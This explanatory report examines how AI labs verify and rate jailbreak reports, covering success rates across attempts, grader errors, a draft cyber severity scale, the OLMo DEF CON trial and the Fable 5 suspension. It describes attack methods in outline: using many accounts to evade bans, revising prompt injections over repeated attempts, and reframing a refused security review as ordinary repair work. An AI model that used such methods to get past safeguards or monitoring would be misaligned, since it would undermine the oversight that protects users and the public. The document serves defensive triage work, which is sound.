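Most people attacking a lab's chatbot are somewhere in between, because the lab can monitor them and ban their accounts. Suppose each failed attempt carries a 10% chance of a ban. A jailbreak that works 1% of the time would then succeed before the ban only 9% of the time, while one that works 30% of the time would succeed 81% of the time. A low success rate can therefore protect a lab that monitors its users. But if the attacker can open 20 accounts, the weaker jailbreak's chance of success rises from 9% to 85%. This is a good reason for OpenAI's safety bounty to accept reports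 of ways to evade bans, and for triage staff to read them alongside the jailbreak reports.

Even without bans, an attacker may need many attempts to succeed. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) describes a public contest in which teams tried to get prompt injections past several defences. Teams that succeeded made an average of 89 submissions before their first success against a text classifier, and 506 against a defence that used a language model as a judge. The numbers varied enormously between teams, and the averages leave out teams that never succeeded. Still, an attacker who needs 500 attempts gives the lab many more chances to notice than one who needs two.

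Whether one success is enough also depends on the task. A hacker may need only one working piece of code. Someone who needs 20 separate dangerous answers, each available 1% of the time, would have to make about 2,000 attempts. Labs can't rely on the number of attempts as a safeguard against biological or chemical weapons, because one answer might supply the only step the attacker was missing.

Reporting attack success by number of attempts would help. In a mid-2026 comparison, VentureBeat found that Anthropic published prompt-injection results for one, ten and 100 attempts on one benchmark, and for one and 200 on some of its own tests. OpenAI published a single score. A triage team can also record success by number of attempts for individual jailbreaks.

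### A worked protocol for the invented report

The researcher reports three successes in ten attempts, and her jailbreak could matter if it works. A lab could verify it like this:

1. Look for her original conversation in the logs. If the answer is there, the jailbreak worked at least once, and the remaining questions are how often it works and how harmful the answer is.
2. Recreate her conditions, including the model version, classifiers, product, temperature, account settings and earlier messages. Prepare a second set-up with the system that is running now.
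3. Decide on the number of attempts in advance. Her interval goes down to about 7%, so 50 attempts per set-up would give about a 97% chance of at least one success even at that rate.
4. Send her exact prompt 50 times in each set-up, with a new conversation and a new seed each time. Spread the attempts over several accounts and different times of day. Use accounts that automatic bans won't affect, since the aim at this stage is to test the jailbreak and not the monitoring.
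5. Send the same harmful request 50 times without the jailbreak. If the plain request works just as often, the problem is real but her technique isn't the cause.
6. Have a grader who doesn't know which set-up produced each output judge them all, and have someone else check every apparent success. A grader that wrongly calls 1% of refusals harmful would produce at least one false success in 300 attempts about 95% of the time.
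7. Only then try variations on her prompt, and log their results separately.

Suppose the jailbreak works 11 times out of 50 on the old system and never on the current one, and the plain request never works on either. The old system's true rate was then probably between 12% and 36%, which fits the researcher's claim. The current rate could still be as high as 6%. The lab should record the report as valid when she submitted it and find out what changed, because if nobody meant to block the jailbreak, the next update might make it work again.

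The seventh step matters because an attacker may not keep sending the same text. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested prompt injections on seven AI agents. The original injections worked on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks. When an attacker could revise them over up to 64 attempts, success rose to 30.66% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65.23% against GPT-5.5 and at least 78% against the other five. Some of the increase must come from having more attempts. Even so, a lab that only replays the reported text will underestimate the danger and may think a flaw is fixed when a small change to the text would make the attack work again.

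The number of attempts should depend on how much harm the jailbreak could do. If it would do little damage, staff can reasonably close the report after 30 refusals, with a note that it could still work less than 10% of the time. For serious help with hacking, 300 would be safer. If the claimed output could contribute to mass deaths, staff shouldn't close a credible report because of refusals alone, even after 3,000. These cut-offs are judgement calls, but writing them down would stop tired reviewers from closing a report after five attempts.

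After a fix, staff should repeat the test with at least as many attempts as before. Going from three successes in ten attempts to none in ten is weak evidence that the fix worked. If it had done nothing, three successes among 20 attempts would all fall in the first ten about one time in ten. Going from 11 in 50 to none in 50 is much stronger evidence, because it would happen by chance less than once in 3,000 times.

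Labs should also send harmless requests in the same format. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu et al., 2026) found that one small model refused 99% of harmful requests written in disguised characters, but also 99% of harmless ones. Without the harmless requests, the model would have seemed to be detecting harmful content when it was rejecting the format.

The researcher can make most of this easier by sending the right evidence:

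| Evidence | How it helps the lab |
|---|---|
| The exact prompt and all earlier messages | Staff test the same input |
| Model, version, product and mode | They test the same system |
| Temperature, seed, custom instructions and saved memories | They can match her settings |
| Conversation or request ID, with date, time and time zone | They can find the log and see which classifiers were running |
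| Every attempt, including refusals | They can estimate the rate and plan enough replays |
| Number of prompt variations tried, and when she stopped | They can tell whether 30% is likely to be too high |
| Number of accounts used, and any warnings or bans | They can judge whether her attempts were independent |

A reporter shouldn't have to make hundreds of attempts herself. She would have to pay for them, and each one might get her account banned. Ten or twenty attempts with a complete record are enough for the lab to plan its own test, and much more useful than a screenshot of the one time the jailbreak worked.

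## Graders and severity scales: judging what a jailbreak produced

In the worked example, the invented researcher's jailbreak succeeded 11 times in 50 (22%), but those successes depend on a grader's judgment of the code produced. If the grader labeled broken code as working attacks, the jailbreak matters less than its success rate suggests. If it also labeled some working attacks as harmless exercises, the true rate is above 22%.

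### Answers that only look harmful

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) reports that early jailbreak researchers often counted any reply that didn't open with a stock refusal phrase as a success. That rule counts a model as jailbroken even if it agrees to help and then rambles. Other researchers reused filters for toxic language, which can flag an insult that doesn't answer the request and miss a dangerous answer that is polite.

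StrongREJECT, a 2024 grader, tries to separate apparent compliance from useful compliance. It gives every refusal a zero and rates other replies on how specific and convincing they are. A vague promise of help therefore scores low. But a wrong answer can be both specific and convincing, and a grader that only reads the text may not detect the error.

A lab can often find out whether attack code works by running it against a test system that the lab owns. It can't test instructions for a biological weapon that way, so it has to rely on experts' judgement.

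### How often automated graders are wrong

Mu ran six well-known graders on 330 answers from GPT-4o mini, an older model. None of the answers was an outright refusal, and human labellers had judged 73 of them to be real successes. The grader from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, asks a model for one overall verdict. It agreed with the human labels on 85.5% of the answers, compared with the 78% agreement that would come from calling every answer a failure. Mu's figures imply that the JailbreakBench grader flagged about 85 answers as successes, of which 30 were false alarms, and missed 18 real successes.

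The best of the six, JADES, splits the harmful request into sub-questions, finds the sentences that answer each one, scores them and weights the results. It raised about ten false alarms and missed about six successes. StrongREJECT came second. Mu ran JADES, StrongREJECT and the JailbreakBench grader on the same underlying model, so the difference in their results probably comes from their methods. JADES also did best on a second set of 400 answers, but the JADES team compiled that set.

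Published error rates need careful reading. For *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), two safety experts labelled 270 responses, and the automated grader's labels matched theirs on 234. The paper gives a false positive rate of 3.7% and a false negative rate of 9.6%, but these are shares of all 270 responses. Judging by the paper's other figures, about 195 responses were harmful and 75 weren't. The grader therefore missed about 13% of the harmful responses and wrongly flagged about 13% of the rest, more than three times the published false positive rate.

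Asking a grader the same question several times shows where it is unsure. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a grader judged each response five times, and a person then labelled 618 responses without seeing its verdicts. On the 341 responses that split the grader's votes, the person agreed with its verdict 56% of the time, no better than chance given how often each called a response harmful. They agreed on 79% of a small sample of unanimous verdicts. A lab can reasonably send every split vote to a human, but it should also check some of the unanimous ones. The person also labelled more responses harmful than the grader did (494 against 402), though this was one annotator and a deliberately difficult sample.

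The largest differences between graders come from Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, who took 100 harmful requests, disguised each in nine ways and sent them all to a small open model. Eight graders then sorted the same 900 responses into refusals, evasions, compliance and gibberish, using the same instructions. These are the results for five of them:

| Grader | Share judged compliant | Share judged not to be refusals |
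|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0% | 38.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.7% | 52.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9% | 52.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.0% | 58.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 24.8% | 61.2% |

Gemma 2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash counted nearly the same number of non-refusals, but Gemini counted ten times as many compliant responses. The small graders were labelling harmful answers "evasive". The instructions defined evasion as retreating into fiction, role-play, general education or disclaimers without giving harmful detail, and several of the disguises asked for the answer as a story or a piece of history. Of 26 answers written as fiction that Gemini judged compliant, gpt-oss-20b also judged all 26 compliant, while Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 judged none compliant. Bin Safi thinks the small graders reacted to the style and ignored the content, but hasn't tested this by changing the instructions.

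Llama 3.1 labeled none of 900 responses from a second model as compliance, yet its labels matched Gemini's on 78% of them because most were obvious refusals. A lab that checked only overall agreement might trust this grader and conclude that the tested model was safe. Bin Safi's free remedy is for staff to count how often the grader uses each label and, if they see hundreds of evasions and no compliance, to read some of the evasions themselves.

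This kind of error could easily lead a lab to dismiss the invented researcher's report. Gemini judged 152 of the first model's answers compliant, and Llama 3.1 agreed on only 8 of them. If Llama 3.1 missed her 11 successes at the same rate, a lab using it as a grader would more likely than not see no successes. Running more attempts would not correct the grader's error.

Gemini's labels aren't ground truth either. Bin Safi had four people label samples without seeing the graders' verdicts, and they judged 27% of the first model's responses compliant, against 16.5% for Gemini on the same items. They agreed with fewer than half of Gemini's "evasive" labels. Two people labelling the same responses agreed on 85% of them in one sample and 79% in the other. Some of the disagreement comes from unclear rules. For example, if someone asks how to steal card data and the model explains how to protect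 it, the response could count as a refusal or an evasion. Settling that question changed the share of non-refusals by almost nine percentage points, though it hardly affected the share judged compliant. A lab should write down its answers to such questions before the first report arrives.

### Why rare successes look common

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the formula for how grader error distorts a success rate:

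apparent rate = (share of real successes caught × true rate) + (share of failures wrongly flagged × (1 − true rate))

When nearly every attempt fails, the second part dominates. Here is what two of the graders that Mu tested would report for 1,000 outputs, if they made errors at the same rates as on the GPT-4o mini answers:

| Outputs that are really harmful | JADES would flag | JailbreakBench's grader would flag |
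|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48 | 123 |
| 100 | 127 | 180 |
| 500 | 478 | 435 |

JADES counts harmful outputs nearly correctly when there are 500 of them. When there are only ten, it reports a success rate of 4.8% instead of the true 1%, and about four in five of its flags are false alarms. For the same jailbreak, the JailbreakBench grader reports a success rate twelve times the true one. The overestimates would be smaller in a batch made up mostly of blunt refusals, which are easier to recognise than the answers in Mu's set.

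We can run the formula backwards to estimate the true success rate from the apparent one. For JADES, an apparent rate of 4.8% gives an estimate of about 1%. But Mu's estimate of JADES's false alarm rate comes from only ten errors, and anything from about 2% to 7% would fit the data, so the corrected success rate could be anywhere between zero and 3%. When successes are rare, it's much better to have a person read all 48 flagged outputs, which is far less work than reading 1,000. That person should also read a random sample of the outputs the grader did not flag, since otherwise nobody would notice a grader that misses successes, as Llama 3.1 does.

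### When two success rates can be compared

Triage staff constantly compare success rates before and after a fix, between jailbreaks, and between their own model and a competitor's. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that such a comparison is meaningful only if both numbers measure the same thing accurately. In published research, the two numbers often measure different things. In one study they examined, a new method scored 89% and an older one 31%, but the new method succeeded if any of 392 responses to a request did, while the older one was judged on a single response. They also found that repeating plain requests, with no jailbreak, up to 50 times at a very high temperature worked for 83% of the requests on Llama 2 7B Chat. Another study had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreaks on that model. The two studies used different graders, so these figures aren't strictly comparable, but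 they are a good reason to test the plain request alongside the jailbreak.

Some of the requests weren't harmful. One set of 160 supposedly forbidden questions included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues thought only one of the ten questions about political activities clearly broke OpenAI's rules. A reporter can make the same mistake and claim a perfect success rate on questions the model was allowed to answer.

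Using the same grader on both sides of a comparison doesn't guarantee that the comparison is fair, even if the grader is equally accurate on both. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine two systems that each produce harmful output half the time, and a grader that is 80% accurate on each. The grader could still report that 46% of one system's outputs were harmful and 60% of the other's. That would happen if it caught 76% of the first system's harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 16% of its harmless ones, but caught 90% of the second system's harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 30% of its harmless ones. Real graders also make some errors more often on particular systems. Claude 2.1, an old model, had a particular way of responding safely that graders often mistook for compliance. Jailbreaks that add strings of nonsense to a prompt may also lead the model to produce confused replies, which some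 graders count as successes.

The *jailbreak v0.5 whitepaper* from MLCommons, an industry group that publishes AI benchmarks, proposes measuring how much a jailbreak lowers a model's share of safe answers, with the same graders for the plain and jailbroken requests. Using the same graders is necessary, but their error rates may still change if the jailbreak also changes the style of the answers. The same can happen after a fix. If retraining teaches the model to give a long, cautious overview where it used to give attack code, a grader that mistakes such overviews for unsafe answers will make the fix look like a failure. Staff should check the grader by hand on a few dozen outputs from each side of the comparison before trusting a difference.

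### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Once a lab knows that the code works, it still has to decide how much that matters. After a reported jailbreak led to the suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic began drafting a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Anthropic calls it an early draft. It covers only hacking and has four axes:

| Axis | High score | Low score |
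|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences (4 points) | Existing tools do the same (0 points) |
| Breadth | Works on many targets, tasks or types of attack | Works on a single vulnerability (0 points) |
| Ease of weaponization | Works on the first or second try, and the model does most of the work | Takes skilled prompting and many retries |
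| Discoverability | Already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be (full score) | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential (0 points) |

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0 (informational). Otherwise staff add up the four scores to get a level: low (CJS-1), medium (CJS-2), high (CJS-3) or critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives examples of the highest and lowest levels. A publicly shared prompt that switches off safe behaviour across many hacking tasks is CJS-4, and getting the model to write an SQL injection found in common tutorials is CJS-0. Discoverability also has a middle score, for techniques that an ordinary team of testers could find.

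Staff may raise the final level above the computed one but never lower it. Anthropic lists three possible reasons to raise it: the jailbreak produced an output serious enough to need a response by itself, nobody can fix the jailbreak soon, or it is much worse when combined with another unfixed flaw.

If weaker models couldn't write the invented researcher's attack code, staff would score how much the code helps an experienced attacker, then how many kinds of attack code her framing unlocks. Her jailbreak would probably get a middling score for ease of weaponization, since it works 11 times in 50 and so takes four or five tries on average. It would get no points for discoverability while she kept it to herself, and full marks if she posted it online.

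That is reasonable as a measure of immediate danger, but it means that someone who keeps a jailbreak private gets a lower severity score than someone who publishes the same one. This doesn't matter much while Anthropic's hacking programme is unpaid. A lab that tied rewards to the severity level would be paying people to publish jailbreaks, so it should calculate the reward without this axis.

### Log4Shell at two dates

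Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, logging software that many programs use. Attackers could use the flaw to run their own code on other people's machines. According to IBM's *What is the Log4j vulnerability?*, researchers at Alibaba discovered it on 24 November 2021, and it immediately received the maximum score of 10 on the usual scale for software flaws.

Suppose a jailbreak had led an AI model to find Log4Shell in December 2021. Anthropic assumes for the example that no other tool or model could have found it then, so the capability gain would have been large. If a jailbreak leads a model to find the same flaw in the same software today, the model has done the same thing, but any scanner can do it too. The capability gain is zero, so scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

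The 2021 version also shows why staff need to be able to raise a level. Suppose the technique had worked only for Log4Shell, after hundreds of attempts, and a trusted reporter had kept it secret. It would have scored four for capability gain, nothing for breadth or discoverability, and very little for ease of weaponization. A more modest jailbreak that was broad, easy and public could have scored higher in total, even though the Log4Shell technique would have produced a way into a huge number of computers. Anthropic's example of a reason to raise the level is a new, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique that found it is narrow or unreliable.

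### Two kinds of unreliability

A jailbreak can be unreliable because the model usually refuses, or because it usually answers but most of the answers are wrong. Anthropic scores these two problems on different axes. Frequent refusals lower the score for ease of weaponization because the attacker has to retry more often. Frequent wrong answers lower the score for capability gain because the attacker can pick out the correct ones only with the expert knowledge the model was supposed to supply.

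Staff should record how often the model complied separately from how often its answers were any good, because a single success rate hides the difference. Suppose one jailbreak gets an answer 90% of the time but only one answer in ten works, while another gets an answer 10% of the time and every answer works. Both produce working answers in about 9% to 10% of attempts. A novice may be unable to use the first, but only has to keep trying with the second.

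The retry rule is harder to defend. Anthropic defines ease of weaponization by human effort, but a script can make 300 attempts with hardly more effort than three. Needing retries should lower a jailbreak's score mainly when each retry takes skilled work or risks getting the attacker's account banned. Wrong answers don't always hinder the attacker either. If software can test whether attack code works, a novice can discard the failures without understanding them.

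Sometimes the output is more urgent than the jailbreak. If one of the researcher's 11 successes contained an attack on a previously unknown flaw in a popular program, somebody would need to warn the program's maker, however rarely the prompt worked.

### What CVSS and SSVC do differently

Log4Shell's score of 10 comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023) sets out the current version. Its Base metrics describe qualities of a flaw that stay the same over time and wherever the software runs. Separate Threat and Environmental metrics can adjust for what attackers are doing and for the user's own systems. Log4Shell's base score can therefore stay at 10 while the CJS level of a jailbreak that finds it drops to zero. The two scores don't conflict, because CJS rates how much an AI model helps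 someone find the flaw.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes what went wrong when organisations used CVSS base scores alone to decide what to fix. The scores don't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether attackers can reach the affected machine. The article cites research that found fixing flaws in order of CVSS severity was no better than picking them at random. The US government's cybersecurity agency has since stopped basing its deadlines for federal agencies on CVSS and adopted Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), a method from the CERT Coordination Center.

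SSVC is a decision tree. Staff answer a few questions, such as whether attackers are already using the flaw and whether they can automate the attack, and each path through the tree ends in an action, such as fixing the flaw immediately or waiting for the next routine update.

| | CVSS | SSVC | CJS |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it judges | A software flaw | What to do about a software flaw | A jailbreak |
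| Result | A number from 0 to 10 | An action | A level from 0 to 4 |
| Effect of active attacks | None on the base score | Usually calls for faster action | No axis of its own, though a technique in circulation is easier to obtain |
| Effect of where the system runs | Only in the Environmental metrics | Part of the decision | None on the four axes |

The last row matters for companies that build on a lab's model. Resilient Cyber points out that the same jailbreak poses a very different risk in a customer-service chatbot than in an agent that can change a company's live systems. The lab can't score every customer's setup, but it can tell customers which kinds of product a jailbreak affects.

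A decision tree for jailbreaks could be quite short. If a single output could contribute to mass deaths or shut down a vital service, the lab would start mitigating at once, however rarely the technique works. Next would come jailbreaks that someone is already using to cause harm. For the rest, the lab would schedule a fix unless weaker models offer the same help, in which case it would log the report and handle it in a batch. Anthropic's promise to act immediately on the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cripple power grids or banks, already resembles the first two steps. A tree ranks reports less finely than a score does, so a lab with 200 reports on the same branch would still need something like CJS to put them in order.

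### Where the scale could mislead

Adding scores lets several moderate factors outweigh one grave factor. Multiplying them wouldn't help, because a devastating jailbreak with a zero for breadth would score zero. Anthropic lets staff raise the level, but this works only if somebody notices the grave output and is willing to argue for a higher level. Asking about the worst output before adding scores, as in the tree, would make a grave output much harder to overlook.

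The ban on lowering a level gives limited protection against labs that play down reports, because it takes effect only after staff have chosen the four scores. They can still bring a jailbreak down to CJS-0 by deciding that the capability gain is zero. A developer's interest in a low score could do the most damage in that decision, but outsiders can check the decision in many hacking cases. If a lab names the weaker models it tested and reports what they produced, another team can repeat the comparison.

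*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, would have two US government bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency, do the scoring. It proposes four axes. Three, universality, unlocks and diffusion, correspond closely to breadth, capability gain and discoverability. The fourth, depth, covers whether a jailbreak works for a single reply, a longer conversation or an agent carrying out a long task. Depth would be a sensible addition to Anthropic's draft, because an agent that stays jailbroken for hours can do much more than one that answers a single question.

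*Jailbreak Evaluation*, from 0DIN, a bounty programme for AI flaws, scores jailbreaks from 0 to 10, partly by how many models and vendors they affect. Anthropic's scale has no axis for this. A lab looking only at its own model may not need one, but an independent clearing house would.

Different owners wouldn't solve the problem if experts applied the same scale differently. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether two experts would independently give a jailbreak the same CJS level. There is reason to doubt they would, because official scores for the same software flaw can be far apart, as in Feng and colleagues' follow-up. The companies drafting the scale could easily test this by each scoring the same 50 old reports without conferring.

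The shifting baseline is a more difficult problem. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from an industry body of leading AI developers, acknowledges that today's advanced capability may become commonplace. A lab is right to measure against current tools when ranking its own reports, because it gains little by blocking what attackers can easily get elsewhere. The baseline for Log4Shell moved because defenders got scanners, but a baseline can also move because another company releases a model with weak safeguards. That makes every lab's jailbreaks look less severe without making anyone safer. If each lab treats its own jailbreak as minor because the others' models offer the same dangerous capability, all of them may leave that capability open. A shared scale could reduce this risk by counting only tools that would remain available if every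 participating lab fixed its own model.

For the same reason, a score needs a date and a list of the tools used for comparison. Without them, someone who reads a year later that a jailbreak was rated CJS-3 can't tell whether the rating still holds.

There is no agreed equivalent for biology. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the hacking scale and want similar ones for other catastrophic risks, and they suggest that labs draw on *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026). According to SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, it consists of 542 prompts and a classification of biological topics, and measures whether models refuse hazardous questions while still answering harmless ones. BioTIER could help staff judge how dangerous a topic is, but it doesn't show whether a particular answer was correct or how much that answer would help someone who already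 had a textbook.

Capability gain is also much harder to measure in biology. Anthropic has run controlled trials in which people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. Some had only basic internet resources, while others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Biodefence experts then graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The company has also run a preliminary trial of this kind using a newly discovered jailbreak, according to an Anthropic report on its safeguards. Such trials come closer to measuring severity than any grader reading a single answer, but a lab can't recruit volunteers and experts for every report.

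Publishing the criteria is risky too. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* recommends publishing the question an evaluation addresses and its general field of biology, but sharing hazardous details only with a smaller audience. A lab could likewise publish a severity scale's axes and levels but show the worked examples only to vetted specialists. Those specialists could privately score a set of past outputs, and staff could then compare each new output with the most similar one in the set.

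## Public trials and disputed cases at AI labs

In August 2024, visitors to DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas, spent two days trying to show that a language model didn't perform as its documentation described. The model, OLMo, came from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI and ran alongside a separate safety filter called WildGuard. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that 495 participants submitted 200 reports and won $7,400 from a $10,000 prize pool. A panel from the institute and its safety partner, UL Research Institutes, judged the reports on the spot. Panel members also wrote the paper, which describes their workload in detail but doesn't estimate how often they ruled wrongly.

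### How the OLMo panel ruled

The panel assessed whether each flaw was important, was supported by the evidence, and contradicted the documentation. The organisers had deliberately included claims there that no model could meet, so participants had many to contradict.

McGregor and colleagues compare judging a report to a small peer review. The panel couldn't do that 200 times in two days, so it fully reviewed only the reports that passed quick initial checks. It sent most reports back at that first stage because the flaw seemed insignificant. Usually the reporter had shown one example of a known weakness, and the panel wanted evidence that the model failed systematically.

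Many participants found this frustrating, since one working attack is normally enough to prove a software flaw. To keep them participating, the panel began paying $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for a systematic failure. Participants then discovered that they could mass-produce $50 jailbreaks, and by the end of the first day the panel had stopped paying for those. One security engineer objected when the panel didn't accept single prompts, and again when it stopped paying for them. But he kept talking to the panel, learned to demonstrate systematic failures, and earned $2,350, nearly a third of the total paid. McGregor and colleagues think he would have given up without the early $50 payments, and they recommend recognising single examples, within limits.

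A lab could copy the two tiers, but it shouldn't demand systematic evidence for every kind of harm. That demand is reasonable for reports of rude or biased answers, but a report that a model gave real help with a chemical weapon deserves a full review even if it happened only once.

The panel misunderstood part of the system it was testing. When WildGuard detected a problem, the system prompted OLMo again with added instructions to refuse, and OLMo could still comply. The panel had expected WildGuard to replace dangerous answers with a guaranteed refusal. It discovered the mistake while processing reports, many of which reflected this one setting. A lab that suddenly receives a cluster of jailbreak reports should therefore check its own configuration before grading them one by one.

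The software also caused problems. The organisers had three months to plan the event and combined four existing tools. The combined system recorded every prompt and answer, so reporters couldn't hide failed attempts, and spot checks caught several reporters whose arguments didn't match their data. But reporters had no way to label each answer as safe or unsafe, and the automatic scoring was more confusing than useful. McGregor and colleagues think a labelling feature would be the most valuable addition. For an intermittent jailbreak, it would let a reviewer see which of 20 attempts the reporter counted as successes, and check a few.

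Judging some reports required specialist knowledge, for example to tell whether a chemical formula described a dangerous substance. The panel had experts available, including some on legal systems. McGregor and colleagues suggest that an organisation that can't judge reports on a subject should consider making its model refuse that subject. This would reduce the triage workload, but it would also block legitimate users. For example, a lab without a toxicologist would block students' questions about toxicology because it couldn't check a handful of reports.

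Another participant showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it false. In response, the panel added a line to the documentation saying that the model wasn't meant for legal advice. That removed the contradiction and may help careful users, but the model behaved as before. A lab shouldn't record a change like that as mitigating a jailbreak, because a disclaimer won't deter an attacker.

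It's also hard to tell how strict the panel was, because the paper gives the total paid but not the number of reports accepted. If the only payments were $50 and $500 bounties and the engineer's $1,000 bonus, the panel could have paid anywhere from 20 to 110 bounties, thus rewarding from a tenth to more than half of the reports.

The OLMo trial provides no estimate of how often valid reports were wrongly rejected. Future organisers could measure errors by planting reports whose correct verdict they already know. If they planted 20 valid reports and the panel rejected four, the panel's true rate of false rejection would probably be between 6% and 44%, which is a wide range.

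### A prize challenge and a payout record

In February 2025 Anthropic challenged the public to jailbreak a version of Claude protected by safety classifiers. The 339 participants had over 300,000 chats with the model, and four teams won prize money. With about one winning team for every 75,000 chats, finding the winners by reading every chat would have been impractical. A grader that wrongly flagged one chat in 1,000 would still have raised about 300 false alarms. A contest can avoid much of this work by setting a fixed target and examining only the chats that participants say reached it, though the organisers may then overlook a dangerous near miss.

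The four wins can't be turned into a success rate. Participants could learn from each refusal and change their prompts, so the chats weren't independent attempts, and a team may have several members. The wins show that determined outsiders could get past the safeguards, and the number of chats suggests it wasn't easy.

Payout records are even harder to interpret. OpenAI's public safety bounty had rewarded only six reports when the Effective Altruism Forum post on its 50% rule appeared, while the OLMo panel probably paid at least 20 bounties in two days. OpenAI's reviewers may have been stricter, its systems may have been harder to break, or fewer people may have tried. Six rewards could come from ten reports or from 1,000, so a lab that publishes its payouts should also publish how many reports it rejected, and why.

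### How Fable 5 went offline

The Fable 5 case is much better documented, though mostly by people with a stake in it. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026. It is built on the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a few trusted partners for defensive security work.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that testers had attacked Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before the release without finding a universal jailbreak. But according to SiliconANGLE (2026), Xander Davies, the red-team lead at one of those testers, the UK's AI Security Institute, wrote on release day that his team had made "substantial progress" towards one. They had obtained malicious answers within hours, and after two more days they could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of a malicious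 task. Three days after Davies's post, Anthropic wrote that nobody had disclosed to it a concerning jailbreak that led to a harmful result. Perhaps the institute hadn't yet shared the details, or the two organisations meant different things by "harmful".

Researchers at Amazon were also testing the model. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read their report, describes it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave several models code with security flaws, some already public and some planted for the test. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems, but it cooperated when they presented the job as ordinary repair work. They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs.

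*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports, largely from unnamed sources, that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the jailbreak. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. *Fix this code* (Kahn, 2026) points out that it is unclear when Amazon first contacted Anthropic. But Anthropic can't have had more than about three days to triage the report.

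Officials phoned Anthropic on Friday afternoon and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company. At 5:21 pm Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. It would need a licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, could use either model. Anthropic had no quick way to check users' nationalities, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening.

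### Why the two sides disagreed

Reporters who saw Lutnick's letter describe its reasoning differently. A Bloomberg story in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), reports that he gave no basis for the restrictions. A Reuters story in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), reports that he cited a risk that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia would get the models. Both stories could be right if he named the users he was worried about but didn't explain what the models would let them do.

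Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the government's export control bureau, gave the clearest statement on the record a month later. He told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, S&P Global (2026) reports. He gave no findings from that evaluation and said the order hadn't required a review by other departments.

*How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) relays a Semafor report that officials suspected a China-linked group was already using the jailbreak. Semafor couldn't establish what evidence the officials had, and Anthropic said the White House hadn't raised Chinese access to Mythos with it. If true, the suspicion would make the case for acting fast much stronger, but there is little reason to rely on it.

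The rest of the dispute consists mostly of conflicting accounts from the two sides. The administration's account comes from unnamed officials in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) and Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. It also comes from a public post by the White House adviser David Sacks, which Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* summarises. Anthropic's account comes from its own statements and unnamed people close to it.

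| Disputed point | Administration | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What the jailbreak unlocked | The full hacking abilities of the underlying model | Routine defensive work that weaker models can also do |
| What officials told the company | They spent hours on Friday asking it to act | The first call gave a deadline but no details |
| How the company responded | It refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model | It never refused to fix anything |
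| The decision to release | Anthropic knew a jailbreak was possible and went ahead | The government had approved the release |

Neither side was neutral. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a contract dispute, though Sacks denied any connection. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had just lost its best product.

The disagreement over the Amazon researchers' report on Fable 5 was about severity. Nobody seems to have disputed that Fable 5 did what they reported, so more replays wouldn't have settled it.

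Anthropic's evidence on severity is fairly strong. On 12 June it said the demonstration it had reviewed found a few minor, previously known flaws, and that other public models could find them too. On 30 June it added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. All eight other models the company tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could do the same. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this result, but anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the test.

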